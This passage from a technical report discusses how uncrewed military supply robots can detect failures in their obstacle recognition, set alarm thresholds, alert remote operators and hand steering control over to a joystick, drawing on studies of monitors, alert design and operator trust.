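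Running five models takes about five times as much computing, which may be more than a small robot can handle. Ensembles also miss errors that all their members make, and models trained on the same images are likely to have the same gaps. If none of those images showed netting over a trench, all five models may score it near 0.02.

### Tests for unfamiliar scenes

Another kind of monitor measures how much the current scene differs from the training data. It uses either the image or the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes from the image. One common method stores the activations for every training image. On the road, it warns if the distance from the current activations to the fifth-nearest stored set is unusually large.

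This monitor flags unfamiliar scenes, so it can raise false alarms and miss real dangers. The first snow of the winter may set it off in every frame even if the track is firm, and it may miss a crater full of rainwater that looks like a puddle. Dario and colleagues describe unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error, because models handle some new scenes well and fail on some ordinary ones.

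In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) checked whether three such tests could pick out photographs in which the YOLOv8 object detector had missed a person. On everyday photographs like those in the training data, the best test rated a photograph with a missed person as more doubtful than one without a miss 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The tests did better on drawings, tattoos and bad weather, where the best reached 69%. This kind of monitor is therefore more useful for detecting that a robot has entered new terrain than for catching a missed ditch on a familiar road.

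### Disagreement between sensors and between frames

If a vehicle has both a camera and a lidar, the software can build a map of open and blocked squares from each and count the squares where the two maps differ. When camouflage netting covers a trench, some laser pulses pass through the holes in the netting and return from the bottom of the trench, so the lidar map may show a drop where the camera map shows open ground. The software needs no examples of past failures to catch this mismatch.

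Tall grass is harder, because the lidar marks it as solid and the camera may correctly mark it as grass. A monitor that warned whenever the two disagreed would warn constantly as the vehicle crossed a meadow, but would give no warning in thick dust if both sensors failed in the same way. *TRIM* notes that fitting a sensor only for monitoring is not always worth the cost in production cars, and the argument is probably stronger for a robot that lasts three or four missions.

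Checking for consistency over time requires only one sensor. The monitor takes the last map, shifts it by the distance the vehicle has moved, and compares it with the new one. At 4 m/s, an obstacle 12 metres ahead should be 10 metres ahead half a second later. If it has vanished or is now labelled as something else, one of the two outputs is wrong. Slipping tracks cause false alarms, because the software then misjudges how far the vehicle has moved. The check cannot detect an obstacle that the model misses in every frame, because the obstacle is absent from both maps.

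*Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) describes how a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman at night in March 2018. The car's software detected her six seconds before the impact and classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. Only 1.3 seconds before the impact did it determine that emergency braking was necessary, and its designers had given it no way to alert the person at the wheel. A monitor that reacted to the changing labels might have given that person several more seconds to react.

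### Learning to predict the model's errors

The monitors so far look for signs that often accompany errors. A more direct approach is to collect the model's actual errors and train a second program to predict them. Rabiee and Biswas (2019), in *IVOA*, short for introspective vision for obstacle avoidance, did this for a small wheeled robot that detected obstacles with two cameras. The method has four steps:

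1. The robot drives around with a depth sensor as well as the cameras. For each spot on a grid in front of it, a program records whether the cameras and the depth sensor report the spot as free.
2. The program treats the depth sensor as correct, so each spot becomes a correct detection, a correct all-clear, a false alarm or a miss.
3. It cuts out the part of the camera image that shows the spot and labels it with that result.
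4. A neural network learns to predict the label from the image patch alone. Engineers can then copy the network to robots without a depth sensor.

Rabiee and Biswas's network needs no hand-labelled images, and its output shows where in the image an error is likely and whether it is a false alarm or a miss. Their robot covered more than 1.4 kilometres indoors and outdoors, which yielded about six million image patches. They estimated the network's uncertainty by running it 20 times with random parts switched off. On the 70% of patches with the least uncertainty, the network predicted the right label more than 96% of the time, about six percentage points better than on all patches. Glare, reflections and dark edges at the foot of walls caused most of the errors.

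The depth sensor limits how well the method works. The one used in the study did not work in strong sunlight, which limited the outdoor data. Off-road, a lidar would label tall grass as an obstacle, and the monitor would learn to predict a missed obstacle wherever the camera-based system correctly judged the grass passable. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) extended the idea from four labels to errors in estimated distance. The robot can miss an obstacle if the estimate is too long, or detect one that isn't there if it is too short.

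More recent monitors also use general-purpose image models. Zimmermann and colleagues built one that combines the activations of the detector, YOLOv8, with the output of DINO, a model trained on many unlabelled images. The monitor turns each into a list of numbers and learns to make the two lists similar when the detector has found everyone in the picture and different when it has missed someone. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. The monitor then rejected doubtful photographs, using a threshold that also rejected 5% of the sound ones, and the detector found 84.5% of the people in the remaining photographs.

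In rain, snow and fog, the improvement was much smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. Even in good conditions, the detector missed about one person in six in photographs the monitor had accepted. The vehicle also has to run a second large model on every image it checks, and Zimmermann and colleagues left the resulting delay to future work.

### A comparison on rough ground

Tests on photographs of people are a poor guide to how well an alarm will work for ditches. The most relevant test for military ground robots is probably in *CUSP* (Kang and Seo, 2026), which compared its own alarm with nine other methods on a wheeled robot driving off-road. The alarm warns of dangerous paths whatever the reason the navigation software chose them, so it is not specific to failures of obstacle recognition. Such software picks the least hazardous path available, so it keeps driving without any sign of trouble even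 when every path is bad.

To train the alarm, Kang and Seo had three people review the driving video and mark the first frame at which continuing would lead into the hazard. They used the median of the three marks rather than the logged takeover time, because the person taking over had usually been watching the danger grow for some time. They then trained a neural network on 163 such events and 329 minutes of ordinary driving. The network uses the camera image, the planned path and the robot's speed to estimate the risk of reaching such a point within the next four seconds.

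Twice a second, the program adds the new estimate to the evidence so far, using a method from 1954 called CUSUM:

evidence now = the larger of 0 and (evidence before + score − 3)

The score is how far the current estimate is above the normal level for that site, in units of the normal spread. Suppose the alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 10. A single frame with a score of 8 raises the evidence from 0 to 5, and two frames with a score of 0 then return it to 0. If every frame has a score of 5, the evidence grows by 2 each time and reaches 10 at the fifth frame, two seconds after the first.

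Kang and Seo tuned every method to ten false alarms an hour and tested it at five new sites with 142 events. Their alarm detected 85 events, and the best of the other methods detected 26. The other methods mostly detected visible obstructions, such as bushes filling the path. The gap was widest on side slopes and banks, where the path looked drivable. The same network detected only 53 events when the program evaluated each frame separately instead of adding up evidence across frames.

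Kang and Seo had to adapt several of the other methods to raise alarms, because those were designed to choose a path, so the gap between the methods may overstate the advance. Their own alarm still missed 57 events, or 40%. At ten false alarms an hour, an 83-minute supply run would have about 14, which seems tolerable if each one only makes the robot slow down.

### A second model that judges the scene

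A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Because it has learned from a huge range of material, it can sometimes recognise a hazard that nobody put in the training data of an obstacle-recognition model. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, used one to detect hazards for an unmanned boat:

1. The vision-language model describes the camera image in one sentence, limited to what matters for navigation.
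2. Another model turns the sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A program looks for the closest match among the descriptions of 1,000 ordinary scenes at sea.
4. The boat raises an alert if even the closest match is too different. The threshold is the level below which 95% of the ordinary scenes stay when the program compares each with the rest.

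In a small test, this caught all ten images that the researchers had edited to add a hazard, such as a burning dock or floating containers. It wrongly flagged about 4% of 100 ordinary images. With only ten edited images, a detector that catches just three hazards in four would still catch them all about once in 18 tests. The system can check an image every one or two seconds, so at 4% it would produce a false alert every 25 to 50 seconds on average, though these would probably come in clusters.

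Christensen and colleagues also tried the whole sequence from alert to takeover five times with a real boat in a sheltered harbour. Someone raised the alert by hand, so the trial did not test the detector. A second vision-language model then took about 30 seconds to choose a cautious path from a set that other software had already checked for open water. The boat followed the path at one knot until the operator took over by joystick. All five operators brought it to a dock without a collision.

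At 4 m/s, a ground robot covers 120 metres in 30 seconds, so a model this slow could only help after the robot had stopped. Faster models from the same period described scenes almost as well in under ten seconds. Small cues caused most of the poor descriptions. When the researchers had various models describe 40 harbour scenes, 64% of the descriptions of diver's flags fell into the worst quarter of all results, compared with 1% of the descriptions of fires. Newer models may do better, but ground robots also face hazards with small visual cues, such as tripwires and crater rims.

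*AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model more narrowly, for delivery robots on pavements. The software draws the robot's planned path on the camera image, as wide as the robot. A separate model marks impassable ground in the image. If more than 10% of the path overlaps with the marked area, the software requests a takeover.

This is easy to compute and explain to an operator, but it gives more weight to nearby obstacles, because nearby ground fills far more of the image than distant ground. Suppose the visible path runs from 2 to 20 metres ahead on flat ground. Everything beyond 6 metres takes up only about a tenth of the path's area in the image, so even a wall right across the path would set off the trigger only at about 6 metres, which is just the distance the robot in the running example needs to stop by itself from 4 m/s. A narrow stump would have to be even closer. Measuring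 the overlap in square metres on the flat map would avoid this problem.

Ma and colleagues tested the trigger on recordings of 29 street scenes. If each takeover lasted two seconds, a person would have had to drive 22.4% of the time with AURA, compared with 41.6% and 54.5% with two other navigation programs. These figures do not show how often the trigger was right to fire. The trigger also relied on a vision-language model that compared each planned path with the path a human driver had taken, and a vehicle on a mission would have no such path for comparison.

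### Turning doubt into less autonomy

A vehicle also needs rules for responding to its monitor's warnings. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot with four levels of autonomy: manual control, asking for approval, driving under supervision and driving alone. The robot uses people's approvals and overrides to learn which level suits each situation, and it needs permission before trying a level that people have not yet allowed.

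A year later, Abraham and colleagues proposed that a drone should lower its own autonomy when its vision becomes unreliable. Their example is a drone searching a river for people. The software treats the drone's vision as unreliable if the model's uncertainty is too high or if the current conditions, such as snow, are too rare in the training data. Suppose the drone detects a likely person with a confidence of 0.43, just above its threshold of 0.4. In familiar conditions, it starts tracking the person and informs the operator, but in snow it asks for permission first.

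The proposal also includes a hysteresis band, with a higher level for starting a warning than for ending it. If a warning starts at 0.7 and ends only below 0.5, a value that fluctuates around 0.7 doesn't switch the vehicle back and forth between software and joystick control.

Abraham and colleagues had built only parts of their system, had not fully validated it, and intended it mainly for situations where people have time to respond. Later work tested some of the missing parts. Kang and Seo's alarm detects danger on a real robot but leaves the response to the navigation software or a person, while the boat trial tested the response with a manual alert. Neither shows how well the alarm and response would work together on a battlefield.

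### Setting the threshold

Lowering the monitor's threshold, like lowering the model's own, means fewer misses and more false alarms. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between safety and availability, since needless interventions reduce the time the software can be used. Because failures are rare, even an accurate monitor gives mostly false warnings.

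Suppose a unit divides its routes into 10,000 stretches, and recognition fails on 20 of them. A monitor that catches 95% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the other stretches would give 19 true warnings and about 200 false ones. Only one warning in eleven or twelve would be real, and people tend to respond more slowly to warnings that are usually wrong.

To decide whether that is acceptable, the unit can compare how many robots it would lose to stops and to missed failures. If each stretch is 10 metres long, 10,000 of them make up five supply runs of 20 kilometres. In the earlier estimate, with 30 stops of 20 seconds per mission, three to eight robots were lost to stops per hundred missions, or about 1 to 2.7 per thousand stops. Suppose that one missed failure in five wrecks the robot, and that a stop always prevents the damage. The table compares three made-up settings of the same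 monitor.

| Failures caught | Sound stretches flagged | True warnings | False warnings | Failures missed | Robots lost in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 19 | 200 | 1 | 0.4–0.8 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 16 | 50 | 4 | 0.9–1.0 |
| 50% | 0.05% | 10 | 5 | 10 | 2.0 |

The most sensitive setting loses the fewest robots, even though more than nine in ten of its warnings are false. On these assumptions, stopping is worthwhile if at least one warning in 75 to 200 is real. But this setting gives about 44 warnings per run, or one every two minutes, and an operator who is also watching for drones could hardly examine them all. Two thresholds therefore make sense, a low one at which the vehicle slows or stops by itself and a higher one at which it calls the operator. If the vehicle stops at the low threshold, it should be able to look again and drive on without help once the warning clears.

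Engineers usually set the threshold by recording the monitor's output during driving in which nothing goes wrong, then choosing a level that it rarely exceeds. Kang and Seo did this separately for each site, using only the first two minutes of normal driving. Ten false alarms an hour allows for only a third of a false alarm in two minutes, so in effect they set the threshold just above the highest value they saw. The actual rates were between about 7 and 13 an hour.

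That is encouraging for a robot that moves to a new sector every few weeks. However, the first two minutes of a supply run are likely to be on a fairly safe road near the crew. If the ground further on is rougher, a threshold set on that road could produce far more false alarms than the unit planned for. The unit also can't estimate from normal driving how many real failures the monitor will miss. It needs examples of failures for that, and these are scarce, though it can create some by driving at covered holes and netting in training areas.

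### An early, doubtful warning or a late, certain one

A monitor that waits for more evidence makes fewer mistakes but uses more of the time budget. In the running example, the robot has 4 seconds before it must brake. If the monitor needs 2 seconds instead of 0.5, the operator has 1.4 seconds left instead of 2.9. With the slower monitor, a robot that brakes by itself needs 12 metres instead of 6, which still fits within the 20 metres of warning but would not fit within 10.

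Kang and Seo's results show how hard it is to detect failures early. Their alarm caught only 22% of events within three seconds of the moment the annotators marked. Still, 64 of its 85 detections came more than two seconds before the person watching took over. Two seconds is too short for an operator who is looking elsewhere to understand the scene, but long enough for the robot to brake from 4 m/s.

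The early warning can instead make the robot slow down briefly. If the robot brakes to 1 m/s at the first warning, creeps for five seconds and speeds up again, it loses about five seconds, compared with 20 for the stops in the table. It moves only 5 metres while creeping, and a monitor that checks twice a second gets ten more frames. Most false alarms should fade in that time, unless the cause is a sensor fault such as a muddy lens, because more frames from a faulty sensor contain no new information. If the uncertainty grows, the robot stops and sends the takeover request, and the operator gets a warning that is more likely to be real.

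### Failures that the model and its monitor share

The base-rate example assumed that the monitor catches 95% of failures whatever their cause. Suppose that five of the 20 failures come from something that neither the model nor the monitor can detect, such as a ditch hidden from the camera behind a rise. The monitor then catches about 14 of the other 15, so it misses about six of the 20 instead of one. A test without hidden ditches would still show a 95% catch rate.

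Most of the monitors described here use the same camera as the model. Kang and Seo list their robot's low, narrow view as a limitation, since a ditch behind a crest does not appear in the image until the robot is on it. A second model such as AURA's may have learned from different data, but it cannot recover what mud or darkness hides from the camera. An enemy could also paint or cover an obstacle to mislead both models, and Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that images designed to fool both the detector and DINO could get past their monitor. Vehicles with the same software share these weaknesses, so one new kind of camouflage could stop several of an operator's robots at once.

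A monitor is more independent if it relies on a different physical measurement than the obstacle recognition it checks. The vehicle can compare its track speed with its actual movement to detect slipping, or its motor current with the normal value to detect soft ground. A tilt sensor works in the dark and in smoke. These methods warn only once the vehicle is on the bad ground, but they catch failures that no camera-based monitor would. An up-to-date lidar scan of the route can warn sooner about a ditch behind a crest.

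The computer and the power supply can fail as well. If the monitor runs on the same processor as the model, a crash may stop both and leave the vehicle following its last steering command. A simple, separate circuit cannot judge the ground, but it can stop the vehicle by cutting the motors when it no longer receives a regular signal from the monitor.

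## Alerting the operator

When the monitor's uncertainty passes the higher threshold, the vehicle sends a takeover request. The operator may be looking at another screen or at the sky, so the alert has to get their attention and then give them enough information to act. Any time they spend working out what it means leaves less of the time budget for responding.

### What an alert has to contain

The operator needs to know which vehicle is calling, what has become unreliable, where the suspected obstacle is, what the vehicle is doing now, how much time remains and what they are supposed to do. Suppose the robot in the running example detects a possible shell hole, starts slowing to 1 m/s, and the control station beeps and shows this:

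> WARNING: perception confidence 0.31, below threshold. Manual control may be required.

An operator with three robots would first have to find the right one. They would then have to search its video for the problem without knowing whether the robot was about to crash or had already stopped. A better alert might read:

> ROBOT 2: camera unsure. Possible hole 17 m ahead, left. Slowing, stops in 15 s. Steer round it or press CONTINUE.

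| What the operator needs to know | Poor alert | Good alert |
|---|---|---|
| Which vehicle | Missing | Robot 2, with a coloured frame round its video |
| What has become unreliable | A number without a clear meaning | The camera's view of the ground |
| Where the obstacle is | Missing | 17 m ahead on the left, with an outline in the video |
| What the vehicle is doing | Missing | Slowing to 1 m/s |
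| How long remains | Missing | 15 seconds, counting down |
| What to do | "May be required" | Steer, or press a button to continue |

The 15 seconds already allow for the link delay, because a command the operator sends in the last 0.3 seconds before the robot stops arrives too late. A late answer here only makes the robot stop. If it caused a collision, the alert would have to look and sound different.

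The "continue" button matters because many warnings are false. An operator who recognises the hole as a shadow can send the robot on without driving it. If mud covers the lens, there is no suspected obstacle to outline, so the alert should instead show that the camera is blocked and the robot is braking.

The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *UGV Control Interoperability Profile (IOP), Version 0* (2011), which gives guidelines for American military ground robots, divides alerts into red warnings, yellow cautions and blue advisories. The top line of a warning or caution identifies the failed component, and the line below gives the effect on the vehicle. The operator can hide a caution but has to acknowledge a warning or open its details. The profile recommends an "Operator Intervention Required" alert but doesn't give it a colour, so designers have to choose one. Red would suit a robot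 that is about to hit something, and yellow would suit one that will only stop.

During a takeover, the operator's first deliberate joystick movement should probably count as acknowledging the alert. A separate acknowledgement makes sense for a low battery, but in a takeover it would require a button press just when the operator should be reaching for the joystick.

Operators struggle to follow even well-written alerts when several arrive together. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021), 26 students watched recordings of simulated search missions in which drones changed their behaviour and explained why. Although the students were taking a course on drone software, 83% could not understand or check all the simultaneous events.

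The researchers then redesigned the display to pair each event with the drone's response, such as mist with flying lower and slower. A full explanation, including the video frames behind the decision, appeared only when the drone's confidence was low. In an emergency, the words "Needs Manual control" blinked next to a picture of a hand controller. For a ground robot, the video frames are probably the most useful addition, because they let the operator check the software's judgement without searching the video for the right moment.

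### Where to put the information

The five people who took over the boat in the harbour trial by Christensen and colleagues also described their experience of the display. Three had never driven a boat, and none had driven one remotely. The researchers asked them to imagine being a captain responsible for ten ferries, and led them to the control station after the boat had begun its evasive manoeuvre. Nobody had told them about the hazard, a diver's flag on a blue buoy.

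One screen showed the camera video, a banner and an explanation written by the vision-language model. Another showed a map with the boat's past and predicted path, the hazard's location and how long ago it was detected. All five people identified the hazard to some extent, but several could not tell whether the software was steering or only suggesting a course. Those who watched the video often missed details on the map, and those who used the map paid less attention to the video. They asked for the hazard and the boat's predicted path to be shown in the video.

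They also found the explanation too long. In one run it was 48 words, which take about 12 seconds to read at four words a second. The good alert for Robot 2 takes about five seconds to read, or less if the operator can get most of it from the outline and the countdown.

The researchers chose the participants from their own colleagues and tested only one hazard. They did not compare the long text with a shorter one, so it is hard to say how much time better wording would save. The confusion about who was steering is still worrying, because five people in a calm harbour probably had an easier time than an operator with drones overhead would. A permanent label such as "software steering" or "you are steering" takes up little space and would at least make it easy to check who is in control.

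### Sound, vibration and speech

A display is the best way to show where an obstacle is, but it works only if the operator looks at it. A tone works whichever way they are facing, but it carries little information and can be hard to hear over engines, shelling and radio traffic. It can also give away the operator's position. The American guidelines therefore include a quick way to mute the control station's speaker, and they also have the warning tone sent to a headset. An operator who has muted the speaker and taken off the headset has only the display.

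Vibration is nearly silent and leaves the eyes free. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, tested vibrating alerts in a US Army Research Laboratory study of people who worked as a gunner and operated a robot at the same time. An automatic aid alerted them to people around their simulated vehicle through a belt with eight small vibrating motors, one for each direction, and through icons on a screen that showed the same directions.

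Afterwards, 41% of the participants said they had relied mainly or entirely on the vibration, and 36% on the display. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, with a perfectly reliable aid, 65% had relied mainly on the vibration and 15% on the display. People who scored higher on spatial tests tended to prefer the vibration. Chen and Terrence think vibration works better when the job already demands a lot of looking, but everyone in this experiment received both kinds of alert, so it could not show which led to better performance.

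A belt may also work less well for a remote operator. A gunner who feels a buzz on the left knows to look to the left of the vehicle, but a remote operator might take it to mean the left of the robot, the left of the room or the robot on the left-hand screen. Using a different rhythm for each robot would avoid this, but operators would need some training. Comfort also matters, since a soldier may have to wear the belt under body armour for a whole shift.

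Speech can tell an operator who is looking elsewhere which vehicle has a problem and what the problem is. "Robot two, hole ahead, slowing" takes about two seconds to say. That is acceptable if the robot has slowed down, but it is a large part of the 2.9 seconds available if it hasn't. Spoken alerts also interfere with other talk. Participants in Chen and Terrence's study had to answer a spoken question every 33 seconds. They got about 84% right while watching a robot drive itself and 79% while driving one by joystick, so operators may take in a little less of what they hear once they have taken over.

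A reasonable alert would be a vibration or short tone, followed by a spoken phrase that includes the vehicle's name, with all other information shown in the video. This is a design judgement, and a unit would have to test it with its own radios and noise. The unit should also check that operators can distinguish the alert from a drone detector, which may go off at the same time.

### Why false alarms and misses do different damage

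How people respond to an alert, however clear it is, depends partly on how often earlier alerts were right. Researchers distinguish between compliance, which means acting when the alarm goes off, and reliance, which means taking no precautions while it is silent.

False alarms should mainly reduce compliance. An operator who has checked ten alerts and found only harmless bushes will look at the video before reaching for the joystick, finish scanning the sky first, or perhaps ignore the alert. Misses should mainly reduce reliance. If the robot has driven into a ditch without warning, the operator can no longer assume the road is clear when there is no alert, so they keep checking the robot's video and have less attention for drones.

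*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, tracked where people looked while they flew simulated drones. Four groups had to watch for system failures while searching the ground. One group had no aid for detecting failures, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. According to Chen and Terrence's summary, frequent false alarms made people worse at the task the aid supported, while frequent misses did more harm to their other work because they had to keep checking for failures themselves.

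Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens also found in 2006 that the two effects were largely independent. However, in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked whether false alarms are worse than misses. Chen and Terrence report that in the published version of this work, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. False alarms also harmed the other tasks at least as much as misses did, possibly because people stopped trusting the aid altogether.

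Chen and Terrence thought that differences between people might explain the conflict. They recruited 24 students and gave half an aid prone to false alarms and half an aid prone to misses. Both aids were right in 12 cases out of 20. Each participant went on three simulated drives of about 15 minutes. In one they watched a self-driving robot's video, in another they also examined its still images, and in the third they drove the robot by joystick.

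| | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that were right | 10 of 18 | 2 of 2 |
| Silences that were right | 2 of 2 | 10 of 18 |
| Hostile figures found around own vehicle while watching the robot's video | 78% | 61% |
| The same, while also examining its images | 55% | 53% |
| The same, while driving it by joystick | 64% | 50% |
| Figures found with the robot while watching its video | 91% | 91% |
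| The same, while also examining its images | 64% | 74% |
| The same, while driving it by joystick | 77% | 64% |

The joystick results fit the theory. People whose aid missed a lot could not rely on its silence, and they found fewer figures with the robot. But when people examined the robot's images, the aid prone to false alarms was worse, which the theory does not predict.

Which aid worked better depended on how participants rated, in a questionnaire, their own ability to divide their attention. Those with high ratings did better with the aid prone to misses, apparently because they ignored many of the other aid's alerts and kept looking for themselves. Those with lower ratings did better with the aid prone to false alarms. They followed its alerts, whereas with the other aid they seem to have relied too much on the absence of alerts. This explanation of the conflicting results is plausible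 but not settled, because only 12 people used each aid, and the groups were smaller still once the researchers divided them by questionnaire score.

The aids in this study also err differently from a reliability monitor. Chen and Terrence cite a review by Wickens and Dixon, which found that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than none. The most sensitive monitor in the base-rate example is well above that threshold, since it is right about 98% of the stretches, but only one in eleven or twelve of its warnings is real. For Chen and Terrence's aid prone to false alarms, more than half are. A single reliability percentage is therefore a poor guide to how an operator will respond to an alert.

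When such a monitor gives no alert, by contrast, it is almost always right. Operators will therefore learn to doubt its alerts and to assume all is well without one, which is sensible most of the time. But when the monitor misses a failure, the operator has good reason to be looking elsewhere. Telling operators which failures the monitor cannot detect might help, as Chen and Terrence recommend for automated systems generally. A crew that knows its monitor cannot detect ditches behind a crest can watch the video at crests and look for drones in between.

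### One alarm or several levels

A single alarm treats a slight doubt and a near certainty alike. A likelihood alarm has several levels, each of which stands for a different chance that something is wrong. The psychologist Robert Sorkin and colleagues described such displays in 1988. The three made-up monitor settings in the earlier comparison show what an operator might gain. If each becomes a level of one alarm, the warnings from five supply runs divide up like this:

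| Level | Real failures | False warnings | Share that is real | Warnings per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red: passes even the strictest threshold | 10 | 5 | 67% | 3 |
| Yellow: passes the middle threshold | 6 | 45 | 12% | 10 |
| Blue: passes only the most sensitive threshold | 3 | 150 | 2% | 31 |

If the system alerts the operator only at the red level, the operator gets three alerts per run instead of about 44. Two of the three are real, so the operator has good reason to respond quickly.

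But the red level covers only half of the 20 failures, so the robot still has to slow down or stop by itself at the lower levels. About one in eight yellow warnings is real, so ignoring them could wreck robots, but an operator called for every one would lose interest. At this level, the robot could outline the suspected obstacle in the video without calling the operator yet.

The levels are also reliable only if the monitor's scores rise with the real risk. If they do not, colours make a guess look more exact than it is. A precise figure such as "31% likely" has the same problem, and an operator in a hurry can do little more with it than with a colour.

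Levels can also show that recognition is getting worse before anyone has to take over. A small bar next to each video could show the monitor's uncertainty over the past half minute. In thickening fog, an operator would see the bar rise and could slow the robot down or get ready to drive. But checking the bar regularly would take the operator's attention from the sky, so a change of level should probably also trigger a brief sound or vibration.

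A warning based on the map can come much earlier. If a scouting robot has recorded dense vegetation 200 metres ahead, a robot travelling at 4 m/s can warn its operator 50 seconds before reaching it. The operator can finish what they are doing and take over on a stretch where the software still works, much as the Lava regiment's operator seems to have done. This warning doesn't require the monitor, but the map must be up to date.

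### When the drone and the robot disagree

Crews may also have a view from a drone flying ahead of the robot. The drone can reveal an obstacle early, but the obstacle may be gone by the time the robot arrives. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Andersson and Othman (2026) tested how people respond to a takeover request when the drone's view and the robot's view conflict.

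The 33 participants were aged 19 to 58, and six had some military experience. They watched video simulations of a transport robot with a drone about ten seconds ahead of it. The robot's view filled most of the screen, with the drone's view and a map on the right. In each clip, the robot drove up to a narrow passage, next to a truck or between piles of logs, and stopped.

Each participant went through two missions of about ten minutes, in varying order. In one, participants could only watch as the robot waited briefly and then drove on. In the other, the robot sent a takeover request with a still picture that the drone had taken earlier, and participants chose between letting the robot continue and taking over. The clip ended once they chose, so nobody drove the robot.

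In the clips that the researchers analysed, the robot's way was always clear. The drone's view showed a clear way in half of them, and showed the truck or fallen logs blocking the way in the other half. For variety, the mission with takeover requests also included a few clips with real obstacles, which the researchers left out of the analysis.

Takeover requests made participants feel more responsible for the outcome, with the average rating rising significantly from 2.9 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Mental workload hardly changed, at 6.5 without requests and 6.3 with them on a 20-point scale. Participants rated the system as slightly less reliable when it asked for help, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 5.1, although the situations were the same. Andersson and Othman suggest that participants may have seen the request as a sign of weakness. They also point out that participants saw the robot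 get through safely only when it decided for itself.

Takeovers probably take some effort despite the workload result, which came from short missions in which nobody had to steer or watch for threats. In Chen and Terrence's experiment, average workload rose from 61 out of 100 when participants only watched the robot's video to 78 when they drove the robot by joystick. An operator may well find it easy to answer a request but hard to drive afterwards.

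People took over far more often when shown conflicting drone pictures, in 42 of 132 decisions (31.8%) compared with 10 of 132 (7.6%) without a conflict. The way was clear every time, so none of these takeovers was necessary. Ratings of the system's reliability fell from about 6.4 to 2.9 when the views conflicted. During a conflict, people were also more confident in decisions they had made themselves (6.0) than in those the robot had made (5.4).

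Decisions took 3.6 seconds on average, and a conflict did not make them significantly longer, but this is weak evidence that conflicts cause no delay. By mistake, most of the videos showed the drone's still picture four to seven seconds before the request, which gave many participants time to think about the conflict before the clock started. The standard deviation was about 3 seconds, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a second, in which a drone flying at 4 m/s travels 2 metres. The researchers also did not ask participants to hurry, and a wrong choice had no consequences.

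Participants who drove a car at least monthly took about two seconds longer to decide than those who rarely or never drove. Video-game players tended to decide faster than other participants, though the difference was not significant, and they rated their workload two to three points lower. A unit could not safely choose its operators on this basis, because the study measured how quickly people pressed a button, not how well they drove.

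Despite the misleading pictures, participants spent about 22% of the time looking at the drone's view, whether or not it agreed with the robot's. Of the 27 participants whose answers the thesis categorizes, 24 wanted to keep the drone's view, mostly because it helped them plan ahead. Several did not know how old the still picture was, and two thought the drone was flying behind the robot.

Andersson and Othman therefore recommend showing the time difference between the two views. This seems even more useful at the front, where a picture is good evidence that the road is intact if it is ten seconds old, but not if it was taken before the last shelling. Their experiment did not include the more dangerous case, in which the drone's older picture shows a clear road but the robot has detected a new crater. An operator who trusts the picture might press "continue".

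## Passing control from the software to the joystick

Before an operator can drive with the joystick, control authority has to pass from the software to the operator. Control authority is the right to have the vehicle carry out one's commands, and normally only one person or program holds it at a time. The transfer can take less than a second, but it has several steps, and if one goes wrong the vehicle may follow the wrong commands or none at all.

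### The steps of a transfer

Suppose Robot 2 is creeping towards a possible hole at 1 m/s and will stop in 15 seconds. A complete transfer would run like this:

1. Request: the robot sends a takeover request and repeats it until the control station replies.
2. Acknowledgement: the station informs the robot that a person has responded.
3. Display: the station puts Robot 2's live video on the main screen and connects the joystick to Robot 2.
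4. Matching: the station compares the joystick's position with the robot's present speed and turn, and deals with any difference.
5. Confirmation: the robot reports that it now follows the joystick, and the screen shows this.
6. Active control: the robot carries out joystick commands and discards steering commands from its own software.

Some steps can overlap. For example, the station can bring up the video as soon as the request arrives.

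| Step | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The message gets lost, or another robot's alert covers it | The robot slows down, but the operator sees no alert |
| Acknowledgement | The station replies automatically although nobody has looked | The alert stops, but no command follows |
| Display | The video is frozen, late or from another robot | The picture stands still while the robot reports 1 m/s |
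| Matching | The stick or another control doesn't match the robot's present state | The robot jerks, brakes or swerves at the switch |
| Confirmation | The robot's reply gets lost | The screen says "software steering", but the robot responds to the stick |
| Active control | The software or a second operator keeps sending commands | The robot weaves, or steers against the stick |

An automatic acknowledgement is dangerous if it makes the robot wait longer, because the robot could sit in the open when no operator is going to take control. The operator should therefore have to acknowledge the request manually, and the robot's time limit should keep running until a command arrives.

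The link delays confirmation. With a delay of 0.3 seconds each way, the operator can't see the robot's reply until 0.6 seconds after moving the stick, and at 4 m/s the robot travels 2.4 metres in that time. Until the reply arrives, the screen should show something like "waiting for Robot 2". If the label changed as soon as the operator acted, it would be wrong whenever the command got lost. The robot should also repeat its status several times a second, so that one lost message hardly matters.

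### Matching the controls to the vehicle

Most joysticks spring back to the centre, the position for zero speed and no turn. If an operator takes over at 4 m/s with the stick centred, the robot in the running example brakes to a stop within 4 metres. If the operator pushes the stick straight forward in a bend with a radius of 20 metres, the robot is about 1.5 metres outside the curve two seconds later, and on a narrow track it may end up in a ditch.

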